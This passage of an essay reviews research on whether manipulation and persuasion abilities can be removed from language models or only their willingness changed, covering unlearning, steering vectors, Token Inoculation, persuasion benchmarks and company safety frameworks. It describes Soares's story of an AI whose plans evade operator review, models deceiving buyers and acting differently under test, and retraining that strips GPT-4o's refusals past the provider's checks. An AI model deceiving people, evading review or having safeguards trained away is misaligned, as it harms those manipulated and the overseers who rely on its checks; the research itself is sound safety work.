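Preventing fraud also requires knowing the tricks. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, and describes the most effective manipulation as working without the target fully realizing how. A model that powers such a tool has to recognize what its user has missed. Barez and colleagues warn that removing knowledge with both good and bad uses can leave blind spots. For example, a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may fail to notice them or to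 avoid creating them. The researchers also say that keeping a model safe may require some of the knowledge developers want to remove.

A developer doesn't have to offer all these services, though. A program that sorts invoices doesn't need to understand grief, and Hubinger's STEM AI proposal deliberately excludes most work that involves people. The claim about honest work is much less convincing for a specialized model than for a general assistant, which people ask for bedtime stories and marriage advice.

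Honest work may also need less of each ability than manipulation does. A model that warns pensioners about false deadlines has to recognize them, but it doesn't have to write convincing ones. People can often spot a trick they couldn't perform. The gap between recognizing and producing may be smaller in a language model, because it learns to do both by predicting text, but this is a guess that needs testing.

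### Rebuilding from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues make the most developed case for the claim about recombination. Besides the chemical synthesis route, they mention a model that uses basic programming concepts to work out how to attack software. Nobody would put basic programming in a forget set, because that would make the model useless to programmers.

They explain the difficulty by distinguishing knowledge from capabilities. Knowledge, in their sense, is usually localized information such as a particular fact. A capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different subjects, and so is spread more widely through the model's parameters. Each piece may be harmless on its own, in which case a developer who inspects them one at a time will find nothing to remove.

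The same distinction explains why Barez and colleagues think unlearning is better for removing data than for controlling abilities. The effect of specific training records is the easiest to remove. General knowledge is harder because it may come from many documents. The hardest cases are knowledge that is dangerous only in some people's hands and abilities that arise when, say, language understanding combines with reasoning, since these may not come from any particular documents.

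If a customer asks a company to remove her home address from its model, the company can search for the documents that contain the address, and the model cannot work it out from general knowledge. The ability to write a fraudulent charity appeal is harder to remove because the company cannot search for it in the same way, and the model can work out how to write one from what it knows in general.

Barez and colleagues also warn that removal can have unexpected effects. A model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical may find another that is harder to detect. If something similar happened with persuasion, a model without the familiar tricks might use unfamiliar ones that banks do not warn their customers about. However, Barez and colleagues argue from research on other subjects and did not remove persuasion from a model to see whether it came back.

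In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the more radical argument that a system can deceive people even if no part of it is devoted to deception. He called this problem "deep deceptiveness" and illustrated it with an invented story about an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to shut down any line of reasoning that leads towards deceiving them.

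The AI finds that long lists of instructions cause long delays. The delays occur because the operators are reading the lists, but the AI's training stops it from following that line of reasoning, so it treats the delays as an ordinary technical obstacle. When its attempts to solve the problem keep stalling, it restates the problem as an abstract network and searches for a path to the goal, a method that has worked elsewhere. The resulting plan is to send the instructions on a particular weekday, after a dozen or so much smaller requests. This plan evades the operators' review, although the AI never considered how to evade it.

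Every step in the story is useful for honest engineering. Restating a problem in a simpler form is a large part of intelligence, and Soares argues that training an AI not to do it would cripple the AI. He thinks deception arises because it really would help the system reach its goal, and a good general problem-solver tends to discover what helps. A follow-up, *thoughts on solving deep deception*, argues without the laboratory example that you can end up misleading someone without ever thinking about how to deceive them.

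If Soares is right, a developer could remove every text about deception and still have a deceptive system. But his story is a thought experiment, and he calls it unlikely and far too specific. It also concerns a system that pursues a goal over a long period, whereas a fraudster's chatbot may just be following instructions. One reply to Soares is that developers could add a check that translates each plan into plain terms and tests whether it would mislead anybody. A sufficiently robust check would catch the plan in his story, but it would not remove any knowledge from the system.

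### Where the forget set ends

To remove something from a model, a developer has to define where it ends. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that a lot depends on this boundary even for plain facts. They point out that the forget set is finite, while the retain set is everything else the model knows, which nobody can list. In practice, the examples a developer chooses to retain determine how far the forgetting spreads.

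One of their test topics was the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They listed 25 facts to remove and wrote direct, reverse and indirect questions about each. For example, they asked directly how many seconds after lift-off *Challenger* broke apart. In the reverse question, they gave the number of seconds and asked which shuttle broke apart after that time. In the indirect question, they mentioned only "the disaster of January 1986", so the model had to identify the disaster before it could answer.

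For the retain set, they wrote questions in 16 tiers, ordered from closest to the topic to furthest from it. The closest tier includes a question about the year of *Challenger*'s first flight, and later tiers cover the shuttle *Columbia*, other accidents and other space missions. They also added questions with a similar form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, and questions that share a word, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

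Peleg and colleagues first tried six unlearning methods on a small Llama model with a simpler training set, which contained only direct questions and related facts to retain. One method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted material. After RMU, the model answered only 4% of the direct questions, but other kinds of question still drew out all 25 facts. Unlearning also removed knowledge the model was meant to keep. The original model answered 44% of the questions about the retained facts closest to the unwanted ones, but after four of the six methods it answered none. Several of the altered models could no longer identify which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger".

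Marking the boundary in more detail helped most of the methods. One example is GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. With the simpler training set, 16% of the unwanted facts could still be extracted, and the average score on retained questions fell from 51.1% to 23.8%. With the detailed set, only 4% could be extracted and the score was 45.2%. With RMU, all of the unwanted facts could still be extracted, so detailed annotation is not enough by itself.

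This approach works because each question about *Challenger* has a correct answer and a clear place on one side of the line. The time of the explosion goes in the forget set and the date of the first flight goes in the retain set. The closest neighbour of a fraudulent charity appeal, by contrast, is an honest appeal that may use the same words. In simplified form, GradDiff would change the parameters like this:

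θ ← θ + η∇L(fraudulent appeal) − η∇L(honest appeal)

If the two texts are identical, the last two terms cancel and the parameters don't change. If the texts differ slightly, the model learns from whatever happens to differ, such as the girl's name.

An annotator could attach a note to each appeal stating who sent it and whether its claims are true. Training could then separate honest appeals from fraudulent ones, but it would teach the model not to write an appeal when the note shows that it is fraudulent. A fraudster would leave the note out or claim to work for the hospital. The model could still write the appeal, and training would have changed only the circumstances in which it does.

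People can annotate some manipulative tactics directly. To test an automated judge that looked for their eight cues, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers, and more from experts and their own team, on 499 model responses. A developer could build a forget set from passages marked this way. That set would be easier to define, but it would include many honest charity letters that appeal to guilt and miss the true story about the girl whose insurer has already paid. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

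### The ability to combine

The sceptic's argument still has a gap. Manipulation and honest work may share all their components, but manipulation might also depend on a separate ability to select and combine them. Ryle's chess player knew the maxims but not when to apply them. Similarly, a counsellor who understands loneliness very well might be hopeless at a six-month fraud because she has never had to judge when to ask for money. If this ability is separate in a model, a developer could perhaps remove it and leave the components in place.

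The game with the rational program gives this reply some support. When o3 could see the target's preferences, it often chose the right facts to reveal. But it rarely managed to ask the right questions first and then choose its facts accordingly, so having the component skills did not guarantee that it could combine them. Moore and colleagues caution that other explanations are possible, such as limits on working memory or a poor fit between o3's style and a target that volunteered so little.

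However, a layer that combines the components might not be specific to manipulation. Therapists and negotiators also ask questions before they decide what to say, and the hospital's fundraiser also has to combine a vivid case with a deadline and a request. The fraudster may differ from them in having dropped the restriction that the girl has to exist. If so, deletion is the wrong tool, because a developer would have to add that restriction to the model.

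A user might also be able to supply the missing combination. In the policy conversations, Gemini used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when instructed not to deceive. Instructions can therefore help a model select tactics, although they probably can't replace the judgement that a long fraud requires. Roger concedes that a model can relearn tactics from its prompt.

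The reply does show that shared ingredients alone do not prove that no forget set could work. Researchers can investigate whether a separate combining layer exists by looking inside models, or by filtering their training data and measuring what the models lose. Removing such a layer would be worthwhile only if a six-month fraud depended on it and a crisis counsellor could do without it.

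## The view that willingness, not ability, is what can be changed

A good charity fundraiser could write a fraudulent appeal as easily as an honest one. Charities deal with this by hiring people who won't cheat, because a fundraiser who understood donors poorly would be no use to them. Similarly, a developer could leave a language model's understanding of people alone and train it not to use that understanding against them.

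This approach lets a model judge each request in context, while a data filter has to classify a charity appeal before anyone has used it. By the time the model responds, the user may have revealed that he has no connection to the hospital he claims to be raising money for. The model also keeps the knowledge it needs to warn a pensioner about a false deadline. But a careful fraudster won't reveal his intent, and the protection lasts only as long as the model's tendency to decline. The approach therefore depends on whether developers can make that tendency hold in situations they did not foresee, and on who can undo it.

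### Refusals, internal directions and marked knowledge

Refusal training works from examples, so it best covers the kinds of request the developer thought to include. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, found a large gap in that coverage. They generated 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to calls for torture and human trafficking, and told models to persuade a user of each one. GPT-4o played a user who rejected the statement, and an evaluator model judged whether each message was an attempt, successful or not, to change the user's mind. Human annotators agreed with the evaluator on 84% of a sample.

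When asked to persuade someone of the 100 most harmful statements, GPT-4o tried 59 times. When asked directly for help with the same acts, it refused all 100 times. This suggests that its refusal training taught it not to help with harmful acts, but not to refuse to talk someone else into them. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion on around 30% of the same statements, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused nearly all of them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A developer could add training examples of refusing to persuade people to do harm, and o3's refusals are some evidence that this would help.

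A developer can also intervene in a model's internal activity while it writes. Each layer of a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced "persona vectors", which are directions in this space of numbers that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how the method works. It starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language, which an automated procedure uses to collect the model's activity on responses that show the trait and on responses that don't. Subtracting one average from the other gives the vector *v*, which a developer can then add to the activity *h* at a layer:

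- persona vector: v = (mean activity with the trait) − (mean activity without it)
- steering: h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, without retraining. The developer can also leave *h* unchanged and measure how far it points along *v*, as a warning that the trait is emerging.

A developer could try to make a model less manipulative by finding a direction for trying to persuade people and subtracting it. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite, adding directions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers reused the 600 statements but deleted the instruction to persuade, so any attempt was the model's own. Adding directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination gave the model the expected character but did not consistently change how often it tried to persuade. The researchers then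 derived a direction from 36 pairs of persuasive and non-persuasive responses in the benchmark, which should have had the best chance of working, and got similar results. Subtraction might still reduce persuasion in other models, since the study only tried to increase it in one small model, but a direction that has no consistent effect on persuasion when added is a poor candidate for a safeguard.

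Marking dangerous knowledge is a newer technique. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it has to refuse. Their method, Token Inoculation, has three steps:

1. Continue pre-training on a text collection in which a special marker precedes every sentence that scores as hazardous.
2. Train the model on hazardous questions in two forms. With the marker before the answer, it learns to give the hazardous answer, and without the marker it learns to refuse.
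3. Offer the model to the public without the marker, so that it refuses by default.

Lee and colleagues tested this on dangerous biology. Before treatment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 79.2% of hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly and scored 79.7% on tests of biology, virology and non-scientific subjects. The table shows how three treatments changed these scores. RMU is the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity.

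| Treatment | Hazardous questions correct | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Ordinary refusal training suppressed the most hazardous answers, but the model also began to refuse harmless questions. When the models had to write answers in their own words, the one with ordinary refusal training refused 48.2% of general virology questions, compared with 30.1% for the one with Token Inoculation. The model with RMU refused almost nothing and mostly gave wrong answers, but 13.8% of its responses to hazardous questions still contained usable dangerous detail, compared with 6.9% with Token Inoculation.

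Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the second step were correct. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions (correlation of 0.54). This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering medical text made a model easier to train to refuse medical questions. The two results may be compatible, because a model may only need to detect that a subject is unfamiliar to refuse all of it, but has to tell the parts apart to refuse only some of it. Refusing to help with manipulation is like the second case, since developers want models to go on helping with most kinds of persuasion.

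Nobody has shown that Token Inoculation works for manipulation. Lee and colleagues tested it on biology and cybersecurity, and chose which sentences to mark by comparing them with lists of keywords. Emotional blackmail has no comparable vocabulary. Wrongly marking a sentence does less damage than wrongly deleting it, because the model still learns from it. But when the researchers marked too broadly, the model's refusals spread to harmless biology. Marking too much ordinary pleading could similarly make a model refuse to help a daughter ask her father for a loan.

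### How refusals distort persuasion scores

Before relying on willingness, a developer has to measure it separately from ability. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) show in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* that the usual tests mix the two. They ran nine published automated methods for measuring persuasiveness on the same fifteen models, from the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the listener wherever a method needed one, and GPT-4o as the judge.

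The methods score models in different units, such as dollars or changes of opinion, so the researchers compared the order in which each method ranked the models. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, and *d* is the difference between a model's places in two rankings of *n* models, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The value is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

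The mean correlation between eight of the nine methods was only 0.25. This excludes the method in which the model misleads other models in a debate, because its results were unstable. No pair of methods exceeded 0.73. Across all nine methods, seven models came first at least once, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two methods and last on another. Random error probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since correcting for it raised the mean correlation only to 0.29. Most of the agreement came from the smaller models, which the methods tended to rank near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, which the researchers accessed through their providers' servers, the mean correlation was 0.00.

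Dementaviciute and colleagues then checked whether the methods were just measuring general capability. They gave every model one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions, ranked the models by their average score, and compared this ranking with the one from each persuasion method.

| Method | What the model has to do | Type | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
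| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one debate argument over another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into something harmless | Rational | 0.50 |
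| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a codeword without noticing | Manipulative | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain a donation | Manipulative | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false statement | Manipulative | −0.57 |

With fifteen models, a random ordering would give a correlation between −0.52 and 0.52 about 95% of the time. Scores on four of the five rational methods therefore clearly correlate with capability, and Benign Request falls just short. Scores on two of the three manipulative methods do not, and on False Claim the more capable models score lower. The rational methods also correlate fairly well with one another (0.56), while the manipulative methods correlate neither with one another (0.03) nor with the rational ones (0.06). This split between the two types was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the eighteen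 groupings they had tried, so it is suggestive at most.

Refusals may explain why more capable models did not score higher on manipulation. The researchers gave a refusal a score of zero, the same as a failed attempt, so a low score doesn't necessarily show a lack of ability. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play MakeMeSay at all, and both it and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every round of MakeMePay. Leaving out refusals and empty responses raised the mean correlation between methods from 0.25 to 0.34.

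Models also declined without saying so. In False Claim, a model has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false statement instead of supporting it. The rate at which models declined, openly or not, ranged from 12% for LG's EXAONE to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1, and more capable models generally declined more often. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, the ranking changed completely. In those paragraphs, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%.

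If a model that declines convinces nobody, its score is roughly a product:

score ≈ (share of attempts in which it complies) × (success rate when it complies)

Multiplying GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance rate by its success rate gives 0.36 × 0.91, or about 0.33. A model that complied 88% of the time and succeeded at the median rate would score 0.88 × 0.63, or about 0.55, so it would look like the more dangerous manipulator even though its writing is less convincing.

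This is the best available evidence that a model can be very good at something manipulative and still mostly not do it, which the view requires. It has some weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol may have complied mainly on the claims that were easiest to defend, which would inflate its 91%. GPT-4.1-mini both sorted the paragraphs and played the listener. The researchers measured hidden refusals on only one of the nine methods. They recommend that developers report refusals separately from success, and note that testing a model before its final safety training measures ability more directly. They cite OpenAI's 2024 tests of o1, which covered versions with and without such training.

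### What simulated listeners cannot show

The 91% and the rankings don't measure how many people a model would fool. The listener, GPT-4.1-mini, has nothing real to lose, and the hundred dollars it can give away in MakeMePay are imaginary. It can also be far more compliant than a person. In Benign Request, the researchers found that it accepted almost everything unless they told it to resist. Tests with such a compliant listener may also miss differences between strong persuaders, because several of them will convince it easily.

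As a check, the researchers put a Claude model in the listener's place for two of the methods, and it produced similar rankings (correlations of 0.77 and 0.83). But agreement between two language models does not show that people would respond the same way, and the kind of listener can matter a great deal. In Reduce Meat, a simulated person who was easy to persuade and one who was hard to persuade produced rankings with a weak negative correlation (−0.30). Similarly, o3's results changed sharply when Moore and colleagues replaced the program in their policy game with people.

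Simulations also leave out most of what makes manipulation effective over time. A fraudster may spend months making a widower feel less lonely before mentioning money, but none of the nine methods lasts more than fifteen rounds. Researchers can use simulated listeners to test whether a model tries to manipulate, since that depends mainly on the model. Experiments with human participants can measure how well an attempt works, but researchers cannot ethically try to persuade volunteers to join a terrorist group.

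### Willingness varies with the situation

If willingness were a stable part of a model's character, a developer could measure it in a few situations and expect the result to carry over to others. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In one, the model sells a product whose defects it knows about, and a scripted buyer asks five factual questions. In another, two copies of a model divide 100 tokens according to how much each claims to value them, so each can gain by exaggerating. In a third, the model sorts a manager's email under a secret instruction to hide certain complaints. The others are a debate in which the model argues the false side, a village with a shared fund, and a hiring-style committee in which the model secretly favours one candidate.

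For each of the first five settings, the researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated when their instructions allowed it. The mean correlation between settings was 0.055, so a model's place in one ranking gave almost no information about its place in another. The model that was most manipulative in the debate was the least manipulative as a salesman.

The low correlation is only limited evidence against a stable trait. With six models, two unrelated rankings can easily have a correlation as large as 0.5 in either direction. The settings also measure different things. The debate score is how far the jurors' beliefs moved, which depends on skill as well as willingness, and the village score is how many tokens the model kept for itself, which looks more like selfishness than manipulation. The low correlation may therefore come partly from mixing ability with willingness, a problem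 Dementaviciute and colleagues found in persuasion scores.

The results within each setting are more informative. In the village, xAI's Grok 4 kept nothing for itself when its instructions prohibited manipulation and 96% of its tokens when they permitted it, so anyone who could write the instructions could change its behaviour almost completely. In the email task, Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost no complaints even when it had permission. But Meta's Llama 3.3 70B misdirected the unwelcome messages about 20 percentage points more often than the other messages, even when instructed never to let a message's topic affect how it handled the message, so an instruction that controls one model may have much less effect on another.

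The factors that made models manipulate more also varied. When models misrepresented facts, as in the sales task, the main influence was how much the truth would hurt their chances. All six models followed an instruction not to mislead buyers, but without it they misled buyers more when the product was defective. When models misstated their own intentions or acted on a hidden aim, instructions and real rewards mattered more. In the bargaining game, five of the models almost stopped exaggerating when the penalty for it was large enough. Just telling a model that its performance depended on something had little effect. Zaman and colleagues developed this distinction on five settings and then correctly predicted the pattern in the email task, but with so few settings the overall difference was not statistically significant.

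A developer who tests willingness must also consider whether the model behaves the same way outside tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Zaman and colleagues did not measure whether their models did so. This is a particular problem for willingness, because a model that behaves well only in tests can still manipulate people afterwards, whereas a model whose ability had been removed could not do so in either setting.

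### Training that makes a model persuade unasked

Steering hardly changed how often Qwen tried to persuade, but further training changed it greatly. Chang and colleagues trained the model on stereotypically evil responses. Without any instruction to persuade, it then argued for the most harmful statements in 82% of conversations, up from 0%, and for conspiracy theories in 70%, up from 23%. Its attempts to convince users of harmless facts fell from 91% to 6%. The researchers think it may have been arguing for falsehoods instead, but it could also have simply stopped correcting people.

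Their other experiment is closer to what an ordinary company might do. They took a published collection of arguments on mild topics, removed the 280 that used deception, and trained the original model on the rest. The training examples contained nothing harmful, but the model still began to argue more often in most categories:

| Type of statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
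| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

The original model usually gave both sides of a question, but after training it often argued for one. The researchers tested only one small model and counted only arguments for the statement, so the figures may leave out cases in which the model argued against it. Still, the experiment suggests that a company could train a model to recommend products and end up with one that promotes conspiracy theories.

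These results partly support the view, since they show that a modest amount of training can change willingness. They also show that the change can spread well beyond what the developer intended. A developer who trains a model not to manipulate would have to test it again after every later round of training, including rounds unrelated to safety.

### What companies and the European Union ask for

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company measures and how it responds to them. In the first version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. The highest level of concern applied to a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

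In April 2025, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. OpenAI said the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, which persuasion does not meet. It said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators, or as a matter for its existing usage rules.

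OpenAI's measures target what its models and customers do, and none requires a model to know less about persuasion. They also depend on training that is still incomplete. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the models the company offers do not yet fully reflect the document. Even someone who prefers to work on willingness still has a reason to keep the category, because a company that no longer tracks persuasive ability has less idea how much harm would follow if its models stopped refusing harmful requests.

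In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. That August, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* attributes the decision to the cyber capability of a forthcoming model, not to persuasion.

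Google DeepMind went in the other direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite this as an example of developers testing for manipulation before release. They also note that companies with the most capable models commit to assessing several systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, if they follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A commitment to assess manipulation doesn't require a company to remove knowledge of it, and the company could respond to a worrying result in several ways, including refusal training or restrictions on access.

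Article 5 of the EU's AI Act also contains a prohibition, which Chang and colleagues read as covering systems that manipulate people unintentionally as well as systems built to do so. On that reading, a company whose sales assistant started manipulating customers after harmless training could not defend itself by saying it had never asked for this. The prohibition concerns what a system does to people, so a system can comply with it and still know how manipulation works.

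### When someone else can retrain the model

The main objection to relying on a model's unwillingness is that other people can train it away. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's retraining service, without access to the model's parameters, using a method designed to get past the company's checks on training data. Before retraining, GPT-4o refused to argue for between 9% and 39% of harmful statements, depending on the category. Afterwards it refused 2% in one category and none in the other four. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no such checks to get past, and Chang and colleagues used a single graphics processor to make Qwen argue for harmful acts.

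The False Claim results make this objection more serious. The models that refused most often also appeared to be the most convincing when they complied, so refusals may hide a great deal of ability. If a developer releases the parameters of such a model after it gets a low manipulation score, fraudsters may need only a little retraining to turn it into an excellent manipulator. Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who have the parameters, and say that Token Inoculation would need to be combined with other defences to protect an open-weight model.

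A defender of the view can restrict it to models that a company keeps on its own servers. The company can control retraining, watch for misuse and close accounts, and most of its users are not trying to get around the model's safeguards. If the main worry is that a shopping assistant will start to frighten customers into buying, willingness seems the right thing to work on, because the assistant needs to understand customers to be useful. The defender can also point out that removing a skill would protect an open-weight model better than changing its willingness only if the skill took much more work to restore than the willingness.

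Restricting the view to company servers does not answer Roger's original worry, which was about a model that works against the people who run it. If such a model tries to get an administrator's password, its honesty training has already failed, and the developer who left its persuasive ability intact has to stop it some other way. Training a model to have good values leaves that knowledge available if the values fail, even if, as Barez and colleagues argued, deleting specific knowledge cannot reliably give a model good values.

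## Whether understanding of other minds has a separable place in a model

A model whose honesty training fails can do less harm if it lacks an ability that manipulation requires. Theory of mind is one candidate, because a fraudster who cannot tell what a victim knows about her bank will struggle to choose a lie she will believe. But a developer can remove theory of mind only if it occupies a separable part of the model.

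For this purpose, theory of mind is separable if damaging one set of parameters makes the model fail to work out what people believe but leaves its language intact. The damaged model should still write grammatical sentences, follow a long story and answer questions about history. Equal damage to other parameters should not have the same effect. If it does, the model may just be fragile. Since the aim is to prevent manipulation, the damage should also make the model worse at manipulating people.

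### The false-belief test

Psychologists often test theory of mind with stories in which somebody believes something false. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, reads the label and doesn't look inside. A model has to complete one sentence about what is in the bag ("popcorn") and another about what Sam tells a friend she has found ("chocolate"). In another kind of story, James leaves his car keys in a drawer and goes for a run, and his wife moves them to a cabinet while he is out. The model has to predict that James will look for them in the drawer.

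A model could pass both tests by always choosing the label or the first hiding place. The tests therefore include control stories in which nobody is mistaken, for example because the bag's label is correct, Sam looks inside, or James watches Linda move the keys.

Even a model that passes every version of these tests may not understand beliefs. Moore and colleagues point out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to answer the standard question. They also cite findings that models became inconsistent when researchers changed the stories slightly. In these tests the model only observes other people, whereas a manipulator has to use what he works out about someone to change what that person does.

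### Altering a few parameters

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, searched for the parameters that matter most to these tests. They used fourteen Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with one to eight billion parameters, and one model with a different design, Jamba. Their method has five steps:

1. Give the model stories with the correct final word, and calculate how sensitive its error is to each parameter.
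2. List the most sensitive parameters in each of the model's matrices, the tables of numbers that make up its layers.
3. Make a second list in the same way from ordinary web text, and delete from the first list every parameter that is also on the second.
4. Replace each parameter still on the first list with the average of the unlisted parameters in its matrix.
5. Repeat this with lists of different lengths, up to 0.005% of the parameters, and report the length that lowers theory-of-mind scores most.

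The sensitivity of parameter *j* is the average of its squared gradients over *n* stories:

s_j = (1/n) Σ (∂ℓ_i/∂θ_j)²

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on story *i*, and the gradient ∂ℓ_i/∂θ_j is how fast that loss changes as the parameter θ_j changes. After long training, the gradients from different stories largely cancel, so their plain average is close to zero. Squaring the gradients before averaging prevents this cancellation. Changing θ_j by a small amount δ raises the loss by roughly ½s_jδ².

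The third step, subtracting the second list, was meant to protect general language. When Wu and colleagues first tried the method without it, theory-of-mind scores fell, but perplexity also rose a lot. Perplexity measures error in predicting text, and a perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

In a model with eight billion parameters, a list of 0.001% of them contains about 80,000. The table gives results for eight of the fifteen models. Its theory-of-mind scores are averages over false-belief and control stories.

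| Model | Theory of mind, before | After | Perplexity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7% | 49.0% | 6.14 | 7.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.9% | 47.9% | 7.22 | 8.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.6% | 42.9% | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.7% | 47.8% | 7.14 | 7.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9% | 43.4% | 6.85 | 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38.3% | 38.1% | 7.46 | 8.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 55.0% | 48.8% | 13.15 | 14.53 |
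| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8% | 63.4% | 7.77 | 7.67 |

Of the fourteen models other than Jamba, thirteen scored 6 to 23 percentage points lower. Altering the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect. Perplexity rose by more than 10% in half of the fourteen models and by 21% in Llama 3 8B. Wu and colleagues describe the rise as marginal, which is fair for Llama 3.2 3B, where it was 0.5%, but not for the models with these larger increases.

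Reporting only the most damaging list length probably exaggerates the falls in performance a little. Random parameters are also a weak comparison, since most parameters matter little to any one task. A more informative test would be to alter the parameters most sensitive for another task, such as arithmetic, and see whether theory-of-mind performance also falls.

### What the alteration broke

Wu and colleagues also asked the models to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens word for word, to test whether they could still locate items in their context. Most of the altered models did much worse, especially on longer passages. Most also lost accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Scores fell most in business ethics and also dropped sharply in moral scenarios and logical fallacies, while scores in global facts and high-school mathematics changed little or improved. The researchers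 see this as a sign that the parameters support theory of mind and related abilities, although spotting a logical fallacy doesn't obviously require understanding anyone's mind.

The scores on individual stories help to show what was lost. These are the results on the bag stories for two versions of the same Llama model:

| Story | Llama 3 8B, before and after | Llama 3 8B Instruct, before and after |
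|---|---|---|
| Sam is misled by the label | 66.0% → 32.0% | 87.5% → 96.0% |
| The label is correct | 83.5% → 82.5% | 74.0% → 63.5% |
| Someone tells Sam what is inside | 94.5% → 81.5% | 89.5% → 66.5% |
| Sam looks inside | 42.0% → 50.0% | 41.0% → 17.0% |

The first model's results look like a loss of theory of mind, because its score halved when Sam had a false belief and barely changed when the label was correct. The second model seems more likely to have lost track of the story than the idea of belief. It improved on the false-belief story and got worse on all the others, possibly because it repeated the label, which is right when Sam is misled and wrong when she has seen the popcorn.

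Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way these models represent word order. For each token, a model computes vectors called a query and a key, and how much one token draws on another depends on how well the query of the first lines up with the key of the second. Rotary position encoding, which all the models except Jamba use, rotates pairs of numbers in these vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position. For the pair with index *m* in a vector of length *d*, at position *p*, the angle is

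p × (1/50000)^(2m/d)

The alignment of two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. The sensitive parameters clustered around the pairs with the strongest activity, so altering them disrupted the model's encoding of word positions. It also disrupted "attention sinks", the model's tendency to direct spare attention to the first token. More than 30% of the sinks shifted in one layer. When the researchers gave an altered model the opening of *The Waste Land*, a part of the model that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" before the change attended to commas instead.

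In Jamba, which does not use rotary encoding, the researchers found no list of parameters that lowered theory-of-mind scores, and its average score rose slightly. Jamba is only one model, but its results suggest that theory of mind need not depend on the same mechanism in every design.

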